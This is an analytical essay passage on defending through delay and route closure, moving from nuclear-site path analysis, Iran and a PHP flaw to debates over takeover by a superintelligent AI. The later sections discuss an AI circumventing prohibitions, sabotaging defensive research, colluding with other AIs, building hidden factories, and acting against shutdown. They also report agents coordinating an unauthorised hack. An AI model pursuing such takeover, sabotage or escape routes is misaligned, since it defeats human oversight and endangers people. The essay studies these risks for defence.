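People who protect nuclear material have long used delay to give guards time to arrive. Their method, adversary path analysis, lists the steps an intruder must take, how long each one lasts, and the chance that somebody notices it. Sandia National Laboratories developed much of this method. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes an early version that could run on a hand-held programmable calculator.

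Most barriers can be breached, so they help by delaying an intruder after an alarm. Garcia's *EASI Model*, an appendix to her textbook on physical protection, defines the chance of interrupting an intruder as the chance that guards are alerted while they still have enough time to respond. Her formula multiplies the chance of detection by the chance of communication, because detecting an intruder doesn't help if the message never reaches the guards.

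*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), a chapter from a Sandia training course, calls this requirement timely detection. Every path has a critical detection point, the last place where an alarm leaves the guards enough time to respond. The chance of interruption is the chance that at least one alarm goes off at or before that point, so making later alarms more reliable doesn't increase it.

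*Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a set of training slides, gives an example in which five armed attackers want to steal two containers of highly enriched uranium. They park a truck beside the fence, cross it with a ladder, blow open two doors, load the containers into backpacks and leave the same way. The theft takes 155 seconds, and the guards need 140 seconds to respond after an alarm. The site then adds a second hardened door, which takes 25 seconds to breach, and restraints on the containers, which take 60 seconds to cut.

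| Where the attackers are | Seconds left originally | Seconds left after the changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the fence | 145 | 230 |
| Inside the building | 100 | 160 |
| Inside the storage room | 55 | 115 |
| Containers loaded | 50 | 50 |

Originally, only an alarm at the fence would have been early enough, and the attackers used the ladder to avoid the fence's sensors. After the changes, an alarm at the entrance leaves 160 seconds, so the guards arrive with 20 seconds to spare. A fence that took 85 seconds longer to climb but had no better sensors would have lengthened the theft by the same amount without helping, because the guards would not yet have known about the theft.

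The site also installed cameras so staff could tell whether an alarm was genuine. The slides rate the original defence "very low" and the improved one "very high". Under the method's rules, the cameras alone would have left the rating at "very low", because the guards would still have come too late. The barriers alone would have raised it only to "low", because staff would have been unsure whether an alarm was genuine.

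Another example in the slides is an employee who hides stolen material under his coat. He isn't violent and stops when somebody confronts him, so the analysis considers only whether anyone notices. Requiring two people in the storage room, together with two other changes, raises the detection rating from "low" to "very high". The invented government could use the same rule in its control rooms. An adversary would then have to win over two employees instead of one, and each person it approaches might report the offer.

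### Warning of a slower plot

The same arithmetic applies to a plot that takes months. In the invented country, a group needs two months to obtain DNA, six months to make a pathogen and one month to release it. The police have a chance to notice the plot at the start of each step, and then need three months to find the group.

| Step | Chance that police notice | Time left when they notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
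| Obtain the DNA | 0.3 | 9 months |
| Make the pathogen | 0.2 | 7 months |
| Release it | 0.5 | 1 month |

The police notice the plot at some stage with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.72. But if they first notice it at the release, they are too late to stop it, so the chance of stopping the group is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The government could raise that chance in several ways, but some measures that sound useful would not change it.

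| Change | Chance of stopping the group |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.44 |
| Making the pathogen takes three months longer | 0.44 |
| Releasing it takes three months longer | 0.72 |
| Police need two weeks instead of three months | 0.72 |
| Police are twice as likely to notice the search for DNA | 0.68 |

Suppose the adversary could also use a software route, in which hackers wreck the country's power stations within hours, so badly that nobody could restart them for months. The police would have no time to stop them. An adversary rich enough to use either route would choose software and almost certainly succeed. If the government closes that route, the adversary can still easily pay for the pathogen, but it now has a 44% chance of being stopped. In the cheapest-route model, the closure had no effect on this adversary. Here it prevents nearly half of the catastrophes, because the pathogen route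 is slower and gives the police something to notice.

Closing a route may also free people to watch the others. If analysts who used to look for hackers raised the chance of noticing somebody making a pathogen from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of stopping the group would rise to 0.58. This is one way defenders could concentrate their resources, as ARIA hopes.

The benefit disappears if another fast and quiet route remains, since a well-informed adversary will take it. Nobody can run repeated trials of a national police force against secret pathogen plots, so the numbers are also much harder to obtain than at a nuclear site, where staff can test a sensor by climbing the fence. Even for nuclear sites, the VISA slides warn that exact calculations can suggest more accuracy than the data support.

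### When an attempt isn't worth making

An adversary that could still succeed may decide that the odds are too poor. Suppose it gains *G* if an attempt succeeds, loses *L* if it fails, and pays a cost *c* either way. With a chance of success *p*, it expects to gain pG − (1 − p)L − c. This is positive only if:

```
p > (L + c) / (G + L)
```

With a gain of 10, a loss of 5 and a cost of 1, the adversary tries only if its chance of success is above 6/15 = 0.4. At a 0.5 chance, it expects to gain 1.5, so it tries. If better defences cut the chance to 0.35, it expects to lose 0.75, so it doesn't. The risk from this adversary then falls from 0.5 to zero, although an attempt would still have a 0.35 chance of succeeding. If the defences had cut the chance only to 0.45, the adversary would still have tried, and the risk would have fallen by only 0.05.

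Raising the cost can also deter an adversary. If it still has a 0.5 chance of success but must pay 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 8/15, or about 0.53, and it does not attack. So a closure that pushes an adversary onto a more expensive route may deter it even when it has plenty of money. But the chance of success on every open route has to be below that route's threshold. If a route with a 0.42 chance of success and a cost of 1 stays open, the adversary takes it, and the closure has only lowered the risk from 0.5 to 0.42.

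Adversaries have different thresholds, so in practice the effect is more gradual. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, three quarters of adversaries attempt a route with a 0.5 chance of success, and 37.5% attempt one with a 0.35 chance. Reducing each attempt's chance of success by 30% therefore reduces the average risk from each adversary by 65%, from 0.375 to 0.131.

Deterrence works much less well on adversaries with nothing to lose. If an adversary loses nothing by failing except the money already spent, *L* is zero and the threshold is c/G, or 0.1 in the example. Cutting the chance of success to 0.35 would not deter that adversary. A fanatic who values success at 1,000 instead of 10 has a threshold of 0.006, even if he would lose 5 by failing.

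Some adversaries expect to lose by doing nothing. A dictator about to fall from power may face prison or death whether or not he attacks. If he loses *S* by not attacking, the threshold becomes (L + c − S)/(G + L). It drops from 0.4 to 0.07 when *S* is 5, and to zero when *S* is 6, at which point he would try a plan with any chance of success. An AI that expects its operators to shut it down could be in a similar position. It may be impossible to threaten such adversaries with worse punishment, but offering them a tolerable future would lower *S* and could deter them.

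The formula uses the adversary's own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. An overconfident group that believes it has a 0.5 chance will go ahead even if the true figure is 0.35. To deter anyone by closing a route, the government therefore has to publicize the closure. But it then loses the advantage of secrecy described earlier, that adversaries waste money on a closed route and may get caught there. Secrecy is better unless the adversaries have something to lose and so can be deterred.

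### The nuclear agreement with Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration said the deal blocked four pathways to a bomb: enriching uranium at Natanz, enriching it at Fordow, producing plutonium at the Arak reactor, and doing any of this at a secret site.

Enriching uranium means increasing its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a weapon needs about 90%. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67%, to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and to disable the core of the Arak reactor.

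American officials said this would lengthen Iran's "breakout time" from two or three months to about a year. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it started now and went as fast as it could. It doesn't include the additional time needed to build the bomb.

Timely detection follows this logic, since inspectors raise the alarm and foreign governments respond. If inspectors need a month to confirm that Iran has started a breakout, and governments need six months to agree on a response and carry it out, a breakout time of a year leaves five months to spare. With a breakout time of three months, they would be four months too late. Iran kept thousands of centrifuges at Natanz, so a bomb was still possible there, but the limits made an open attempt slow enough to stop.

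The secret pathway was the most disputed. A year's warning helps only if someone knows the year has begun, and Iran had already built Natanz and Fordow in secret. An opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders exposed Fordow in 2009.

Supporters of the agreement replied that a secret plant needs a secret supply of uranium and centrifuges. The agreement therefore let inspectors monitor uranium mines and mills for 25 years and centrifuge production for 20, so they could look for warning signs at steps that any secret enrichment route would share.

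Critics focused on suspected undeclared sites. Iran could dispute a request for access to one for up to 24 days, which critics thought was long enough to remove the evidence. Supporters pointed out that traces of uranium are very hard to clean up. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop called Kalaye Electric and kept inspectors from taking samples there for months, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium.

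Both sides had a point, because they were partly talking about different activities. Twenty-four days is probably too short to hide an enrichment plant, but it may be long enough to hide work that involves no uranium, such as making centrifuge parts or testing a bomb's conventional explosives. The agreement made the secret pathway riskier for Iran but didn't block it, so the official description of four blocked pathways was too strong.

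Critics also objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years. President Trump withdrew the United States long before then, in May 2018, and restored sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. This weakened deterrence in the way the formula describes, because Iran had complied partly to avoid sanctions and now faced them whether it complied or not. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. By 2024 American officials estimated the breakout time at a week or two.

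The agreement kept Iran's known programme within its limits for about three and a half years from January 2016. The parties reached no lasting settlement in that time. Nobody can tell whether Iran would have built a bomb without the agreement, so it is impossible to measure the value of the delay.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But Iran had told the IAEA about another plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day but never did. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had also not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

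That month, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, as Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

The bombing therefore delayed Iran on the known routes, but foreign governments lost much of their warning. Suppose that after the damage Iran would need a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb. If foreign governments discovered the attempt only after eleven months, they would have one month to respond. If Iran needed only three months but inspectors noticed within one, they would have two. Intelligence agencies may still notice what inspectors can't, but they missed or kept quiet about Natanz and Fordow for years.

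### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, the owners of many websites had to decide whether to shut them down to gain a few hours. Researchers had used AI to find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of the world's websites may depend on (Eadicicco and Ziady, *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw*, 2026). The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. PHP's developers released corrected versions on 21 October, but technical details had already leaked (Recorded Future, *PHP2Shell Exploitation*, 2026).

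Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day.

Britain took dozens of official websites offline, according to McElroy's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026). Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, warned of disruption during its emergency maintenance and finished the work at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, according to EconoTimes's *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

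A short delay was valuable here because the fix already existed and owners needed only time to install it. A website owner who shut down for a night could be almost sure of reopening with the fix in place, whereas in the invented country a delay of 1.6 years had a 27% chance of being long enough.

The attackers were slower than officials had feared. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that by 22 October the German, Dutch and Japanese authorities had seen no attempt succeed, and that a German official said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected. But one security researcher said his team had built a working attack in less than a day, so it was reasonable to worry that criminals might do the same.

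For several days it was unclear whether anybody had broken in. The American cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaws as exploited on 26 October, but its definition of exploitation includes failed attempts. Two security companies reported successful attacks and then withdrew the claims, as Greig (2026) recounts in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*.

Firmer evidence came at the end of the month. In *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026), Greig writes that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls, and the attackers had entered most of them on 23 and 24 October. Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese group and says at least two of the machines belonged to an organisation affiliated with the American government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches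 U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) gives slightly higher figures of 25 machines in total and three in the government-affiliated network.

The attackers began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240 that suited a version of the attack they had built for one manufacturer's product. They also needed a second flaw, in the Linux operating system, to take full control. The firewalls ran PHP 8.0, but the corrected versions released on 21 October started at 8.2. Their owners couldn't install the new PHP themselves, as website owners could, and had to rely on the manufacturer. The best-documented attack therefore targeted equipment that was slow to fix, while public attention was on websites.

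On most of the firewalls, the attackers only left a small program that would let them return. Installing the fix afterwards closes the original way in but doesn't remove that program. A delay therefore has to keep attackers out until the fix is installed, and owners who install it too late also have to search for intruders.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an emergency or an overreaction. The known break-ins came two or three days after the fix, so a website that closed for one night would probably have been safe that night if it had stayed open. But its owner didn't know that on 21 October. If a break-in would do as much harm as 100 days offline, closing for a day is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in that day is above 1%. Thousands of attempts were already under way and details of the flaws were circulating, so a bank could sensibly put the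 chance higher than that. A site with good backups and no private data had less reason to close.

A small group of PHP's maintainers had known about one of the bugs for two years, according to Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Attackers apparently hadn't found it for most of that time. Defenders would value such a delay highly, but the maintainers didn't use it to fix the bug.

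The October fix also lasted only a month before somebody found a way around it. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, describes a flaw disclosed in November that reopens the same path if something interrupts PHP while it is overwriting a visitor's stored data. Engineers who fix one flaw at a time may have to keep making fixes that only delay attackers. A proof covering all the code that handles stored data could have closed the path permanently, if the specification had accounted for interruptions.

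## Whether closing some routes helps against a far more capable AI

The hackers who exploited PHP2Shell took days to achieve their first known break-ins, and most website owners could install the fix in that time. An AI far more capable than its opponents might not give them days. Many of the people who worry most about such an AI think that closing some routes would do little to stop it. Their argument has three premises:

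1. A sufficiently capable AI finds any route that is open.
2. Some route stays open, because nobody can prove that people and biology are safe, or prove anything about a route they haven't thought of.
3. Switching to that route costs the AI little compared with its slack, or spare resources.

If all three are true, closing some routes leaves the risk about the same. In the invented country, an adversary with 100 units of resources still had enough to use the last route after the government closed the other three. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, might have the equivalent of millions of units.

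The argument depends on every premise, because an AI can use an open route only if it has found the route and has the means to use it.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky's phrase "nearest unblocked strategy" describes how an AI might get around a series of prohibitions. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. The AI plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and when they penalise every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to force drugs on anybody, it considers paying humans to do so, then an advertising campaign for heroin. After each patch, the AI's best remaining plan closely resembles the one just blocked. Eventually it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and it finds a way to alter people's brains that no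 patch covers.

The story is about an AI's goals, but something similar can happen when a government closes routes. A saboteur who can't break into a control system may persuade a technician to run his program there. This would have the same effect, and he could still use much of his preparation. Switching to the nearest open route may therefore take little extra effort, as the premise assumes.

According to Arbital, the problem arises when an AI is searching for anything that achieves its goal, in a domain too rich for anyone to describe every option similar to the blocked one. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a programmer who forbids the centre can check that no other square does the same job. Outside simple games, another chemical or trick can usually replace the blocked one.

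The program with a hundred slots of memory is more like noughts and crosses, because every case can be covered. Its proof holds for all 4.3 billion possible inputs, so an attacker can't find a slightly different number that also overwrites the password check. The staff of a power station are a rich domain, and no list of forbidden requests will cover everything a caller might ask them to do. A proof can end the series of patches to a program, but the adversary can still look for other ways to attack, such as through the staff.

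Arbital recommends letting an AI do only what people have approved, instead of letting it do anything they haven't forbidden. A DNA synthesiser that makes only signed sequences works this way, unlike one that checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences. The drawback is that the stricter machine also won't make harmless sequences until somebody approves them.

Paul, a commenter on the entry, agreed that endless patching was hopeless. He took this as a reason to avoid AI systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal, and expected most reasonable developers to do the same. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes looking for patches general enough to cover many bad strategies at once. Both are ways to keep an AI from wanting to do harm, so they don't help a government that already faces an AI looking for a way to cause a catastrophe.

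### Whether an AI would find the open route

Events in 2026 made the premise about finding routes more plausible. OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days, using a message board that nobody had authorised, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

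The testers hadn't planned for either outcome, so the agents had in effect used unlisted routes. But nobody knows how many other openings the agents missed. The agents were also attacking software, where an attacker can try many things quickly and often learns at once whether they worked. Testing a pathogen or winning an employee's trust takes longer, and a failed attempt may alert someone.

How much closing routes helps depends heavily on how good the AI is at finding them. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of finding each of four open routes, independently. Closing three of them cuts its chance of finding at least one from 34% to 10%. If it has a 99% chance of finding each, the same closures cut its chance only from almost 100% to 99%.

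### Buterin's countermeasures

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 takes control, releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030, and kills almost everyone.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, disputes that ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. The same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that a world capable of that could also equip its buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses.

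He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it another threefold, and a modest boost to immunity another 1.5-fold. Together these would cut spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would instead infect 0.83 on average, and the outbreak would shrink.

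This depends on how widely people adopt the measures. If the air improvements cut transmission only twofold and the early warnings only 1.5-fold, the total reduction would be 4.5-fold, and each infected person would infect more than three others. Even a shrinking outbreak can be large. If each infected person infects 0.83 others on average, every person infected at the start leads to six cases in total, so an attack that began in many cities could do enormous harm. Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. He claims only that the AI would be unlikely to win cleanly, and that the prospect of partial failure might deter it.

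On hacking, he expects the advantage to move to defenders, because developers will be able to run the best bug-finding AI on their code before releasing it. He thinks two kinds of bug will remain: those that arise because it is hard to describe what people want, and those in software that isn't critical to security. He says neither should let an attacker take over "the thing keeping us alive". He seems to dismiss the first kind too quickly, since the software on the HACMS aircraft that crossed its boundary was critical and its specification was still wrong.

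Buterin adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code, superintelligence must be less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI will be excellent at attack but no use for defence. But it reassures defenders only if some of those copies work for them.

He proposes countering persuasion by giving each person an AI that is loyal to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI that was only slightly less capable than the persuader. Getting one to everybody in time would be very difficult, so he suggests that it matters most for politicians, civil servants and certain company employees to have one.

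In a 2024 interview with Buterin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin pointed out that engineers can fix a flaw in a program almost as soon as an AI finds it, but nobody can rewrite the human body or mind. Buterin answered that people need machines between them and the world, like the cryptocurrency wallets that already warn users about suspicious payments. This makes more sense for persuasion than for pathogens, since an AI can check a message before a person reads it. Training such an AI is still difficult, because it is much easier to measure whether a message changed somebody's mind than whether it should have.

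Yudkowsky doubts anyone will build such defences in time. He asked why, if defensive AI keeps pace with harmful AI, no AI could yet talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. He added that even Covid hadn't led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences. His examples give good reason to worry about medicine and public health, but software has a somewhat better record, as the response to the PHP flaws showed.

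### Who would build the defences

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied to Buterin point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He grants that defenders could foil any particular strategy, including biological weapons, if a rival company with a trustworthy AI prepared carefully, but he doesn't expect such a company to exist. By that stage of the scenario, the leading American company has absorbed or defeated its competitors, and its AIs are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals nobody intended. The leading Chinese AI is misaligned too, and American officials wouldn't trust its advice anyway.

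Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, made two further objections. He thought a superintelligence would probably choose a better mechanism than any that people can describe, so showing that each familiar weapon might fail proves little. He also pointed out that in this scenario AIs allied with the attacker would develop the defensive technology, so they could fail to produce an invention that would stop them, or produce a poor version of it.

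The point about better mechanisms amounts to assuming that the unlisted route is very likely to succeed. This is a reasonable guess about an AI much cleverer than we are, but still only a guess. Buterin's arguments can't refute it, because they concern already known weapons.

Tom Davidson thought people might catch an AI that sabotaged its defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects, and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back.

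Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. Many people would like the company to adopt rules that limit its own power. It doesn't adopt the rules that outside experts would rank highest, and hardly anybody treats this as proof of bad intentions. In the same way, an AI could work hard on many impressive defences and neglect the few that would stop it.

An omission might not be convincing evidence that the AI is dishonest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dishonest AI leaves out three crucial ideas and the experts have a 30% chance of thinking of each. They will notice at least one omission with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But experts often disagree with honest advisers too, so suppose an honest AI's list would lack one of their favourite ideas half the time. Someone who was evenly divided about the AI's honesty would then become only 57% confident that it was dishonest after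 noticing an omission. The test works much better if honest lists rarely have such omissions, and a company could measure how often they do using weaker AIs it already trusts.

Lukas Finnveden thought much depended on who applied the pressure. OpenAI can ignore a few non-profits, but would find it harder to ignore the American government and most of civil society. He thought a company united in demanding good defences would have that kind of influence over its AI. Kokotajlo agreed that a united company would be different, but he expected the company's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to be suspicious.

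Formal verification is partly an exception to Demski's worry about sabotage, because defenders can check an untrusted AI's proof mechanically, which they can't do with a new vaccine. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that a superintelligence would get around even mathematical guarantees by exploiting bugs in the checker, or by leading people to misunderstand what its tools do. The danger from bugs seems manageable, since a checker can be small enough for people to examine closely, and they can use several written by different teams. Misunderstanding is more serious because, if the AI also drafts the specification, it could prove something subtly different from what people wanted, and every checker would accept it.

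Having several superintelligences might not help if they cooperated. Finnveden thought that misaligned ones would probably join forces to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none would side with people instead. He argued that one AI could inform on the others for a reward, and that legal institutions make people's promises more credible than those of AIs plotting to break the law. Finnveden replied that people probably wouldn't offer a large share of all future resources, and that once the AIs were capable enough, people couldn't tell which one was lying. Davidson thought a small share might be enough for an AI that gained little from having more.

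The Hugging Face hack gives some support to Finnveden's view, because many agents worked together without permission. But they all came from one company, and no one appears to have offered any of them a reward for informing on the others.

### How much a lead of six months matters

Kokotajlo thinks defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems tolerable because both a takeover and the defences against it require years of physical construction.

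Suppose the attacking AI designs its weapon today and the defending AI designs a countermeasure six months later. Each side then takes the same time to build its design, working at a steady pace.

| Time each side needs to build | Share of the defence in place when the attack is ready |
| --- | --- |
| 24 months | 75% |
| 12 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 0% |
| 3 months | 0%, with construction still three months away |

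Davidson is right if construction stays slow, and Kokotajlo if AI makes it fast. Defenders may also need more time than an attacker, who needs only one working weapon, because they may have to equip every large building in a country. If the weapon takes six months to build and the defence takes 24, defenders who start six months after the attacker will have built nothing when the attack comes. Even if they start at the same time, they will have built only a quarter of the defence.

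Buterin replies that if the AI in the scenario can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to install lamps and air filters. Defenders can also start on existing measures before superintelligence arrives, which gives them a head start on some routes, though not on an attack nobody has imagined.

A lead of a given length also matters more if AI progress is accelerating. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin explained that AIs keep the same relative strengths if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but that the leader pulls further ahead if growth is faster than exponential.

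Suppose an AI's yearly growth rate equals its current capability, so that an AI with a capability of 2 grows twice as fast as one with a capability of 1. If it starts at x₀, its capability after *t* years is:

```
x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀ × t)
```

The leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 times |
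| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

With ordinary exponential growth, the advantage would have stayed at 1.1 times. No real AI could follow this formula for long, because it soon gives infinite capability. But even a few months of such growth could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Buterin's worst case is a single discovery that suddenly multiplies the leader's power and lets it find all the other improvements first.

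Power may also grow more slowly than capability. Suppose an AI's chance of winning a conflict depends on the base-10 logarithm of how much thinking it can do. An AI that does a trillion units of thinking then scores 12, and a rival that does a billion scores 9. The first AI does a thousand times as much thinking but is only a third stronger, so a rival with more factories and weapons might still win. If power instead grows in proportion to thinking, the rival has almost no chance. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for a conflict between AIs.

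Buterin and Kokotajlo therefore disagree less about defence than they seem to. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead and nobody else even somewhat keeps up. Kokotajlo expects this to happen, but Buterin thinks people can still avoid it, partly by spreading AI technology more widely.

Spreading AI more widely also carries a risk for the invented country, because the same open models that keep defenders close to the leading AI also help human groups that want to make a pathogen. Whether wider access makes the country safer depends on which adversary is more dangerous, the leading AI or these groups. A government that fears both may prefer to share defensive tools widely and restrict the most dangerous abilities.

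### Whether a strong defence can make up for a weak one

The computer scientist Wei Dai thinks AI will speed up many branches of technology at once, and that an advantage for attackers in just one of them could be enough to cause human extinction. Wiblin put this to Buterin in the 80,000 Hours interview, and Buterin answered that defence in some domains can compensate for weakness in others. Cannons made castles obsolete, for example, but he thought it unclear whether war as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

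The obvious objection is that a defense against one kind of attack, such as vaccines against a pathogen or secure computers against hacking, doesn't stop other kinds. The example from war isn't reassuring either, because nuclear weapons give attackers a huge advantage. Countries have avoided nuclear war mostly by threatening to retaliate, which doesn't protect their cities if the threat fails to deter an attack.

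Strong defences in one domain can make up for weak ones in another only if both domains lie on the same route. Perfect software security would stop an adversary who has to steal a pathogen's design from a laboratory's computers, even if biological defences are hopeless, but it wouldn't stop one who can make the pathogen without breaking into anything. Buterin made a narrower claim in the same interview, that fixing cybersecurity would disable the whole class of disasters in which an AI hacks things. That claim is more defensible, but it leaves the other classes of disaster open.

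Software security can also protect the defences against other routes. Buterin's biological countermeasures depend on three conditions: that local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, that Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences at once, and that it doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. Virus detectors and automatic ventilation need working computers, and an AI that could switch them off would make its pathogen more dangerous.

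In the invented example so far, hardening leaves the other routes unchanged. Suppose instead that the country's biological defences depend on computers, and stop 80% of pathogen attacks when those computers work but none when an adversary has disabled them. If an AI has a 50% chance of disabling the computers, its pathogen attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Hardening those computers as well lowers the probability to 0.2, which leaves the pathogen route open but makes it a third as likely to succeed.

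This makes software security more valuable than a simple count of routes suggests, as long as there are biological defences for it to protect. If the country had no virus detectors, better software security would not change the pathogen's chance of success.

Kokotajlo thinks such measures could prevent an AI from winning suddenly and completely, but not from winning more slowly. Even if France's power grid and networks could resist a superintelligent hacker, he argues, France would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Virus detectors and secure software don't close this route to an AI that already controls both countries' industry.

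### An AI with its own infrastructure

A misaligned AI might also avoid protected infrastructure by building its own. It could hide factories, perhaps underground or away from Earth, and have machines there make more machines until it had whatever it needed. Proofs about the world's existing power stations, laboratories and chips would not apply to anything it built.

People who favour provably safe infrastructure take this possibility seriously. One suggestion is a worldwide network of sensors that provably report nothing except a specified danger, such as a hidden AI facility. Countries that distrust each other might accept these sensors more readily than ordinary inspections. But the sensors would have to cover every place where an AI could hide, and the specification would have to describe a facility that nobody has seen. The longer-term proposal is to run all AIs on a single provably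 safe infrastructure, but the period before it exists would still be dangerous.

The hidden factory is vulnerable while the AI is setting it up. Before the machines can copy themselves, the AI needs money, equipment, electricity and somebody or something to assemble the first ones. It has to get these through the ordinary economy, and it may have little to spare. A government that made computers hard to break into and checked who was buying advanced machinery could stop the AI at that stage, even if the same measures would be useless ten years later.

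The premise that an AI can easily switch routes is weaker when the AI has few spare resources. A superintelligence that controls half the world's industry has the resources for almost any route, but an AI that has just escaped from a laboratory may not have enough for even one. Closing routes therefore helps most if people do it while the AI is still weak. But if a misaligned AI becomes powerful because people willingly give it factories and armies, as in *AI 2027*, it never goes through that vulnerable stage.

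### Which adversaries the argument fits

The three premises are not equally true of every adversary. The table gives a rough judgement for four kinds.

| Adversary | Finds any open route? | Faces an open route? | Switches cheaply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human misusers | Usually not | Yes | Usually not, except for rich states |
| Current AI models | Not reliably, but they find some that people miss | Yes | Probably not outside software |
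| Somewhat superhuman AI | Often | Yes | Depends on its lead and its access to factories and people |
| Superintelligence | Probably | Almost certainly, unless defenders have comparable AI | Probably, once it is established |

The sceptical argument applies only weakly to most human groups, because they know few routes and have limited money. AI eases both limits by suggesting alternatives and supplying missing skills. That is a reason to expect closures to stop fewer people each year, though not to expect them to fail entirely.

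Current models work mainly through computers, so making software more secure prevents much of what they could do without human help. They can still persuade or pay people to act for them. Even so, containing them is worthwhile, because a model that stays under its developers' control can help build better defences.

Somewhat superhuman AI is the hardest case to judge and perhaps the most important. Such an AI would beat the best people at many tasks but could still lose to a determined society with good AI of its own, so closing a few routes might decide the outcome. If the AI had to hack to get money, disable virus detectors and hide its activities, secure software would make all three harder.

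Against an established superintelligence with no equal, the sceptical argument is probably right. Even then, Carlsmith points out that restricting an AI's options isn't all or nothing, because making success harder can still affect its incentives. Closures that cut its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3 might make an attempt no longer worthwhile, especially if the AI was already comfortable and had a lot to lose. A reduction from 0.999 to 0.99 would almost certainly make no difference. An AI that expected to grow stronger could also wait until its chances improved.

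A government can't choose which of these adversaries it will face, and the first three may well come before the fourth. An argument that closing routes would fail against a superintelligence is therefore a poor reason to leave them open now, though it is a much better reason not to build a superintelligence on the assumption that closed routes will contain it.

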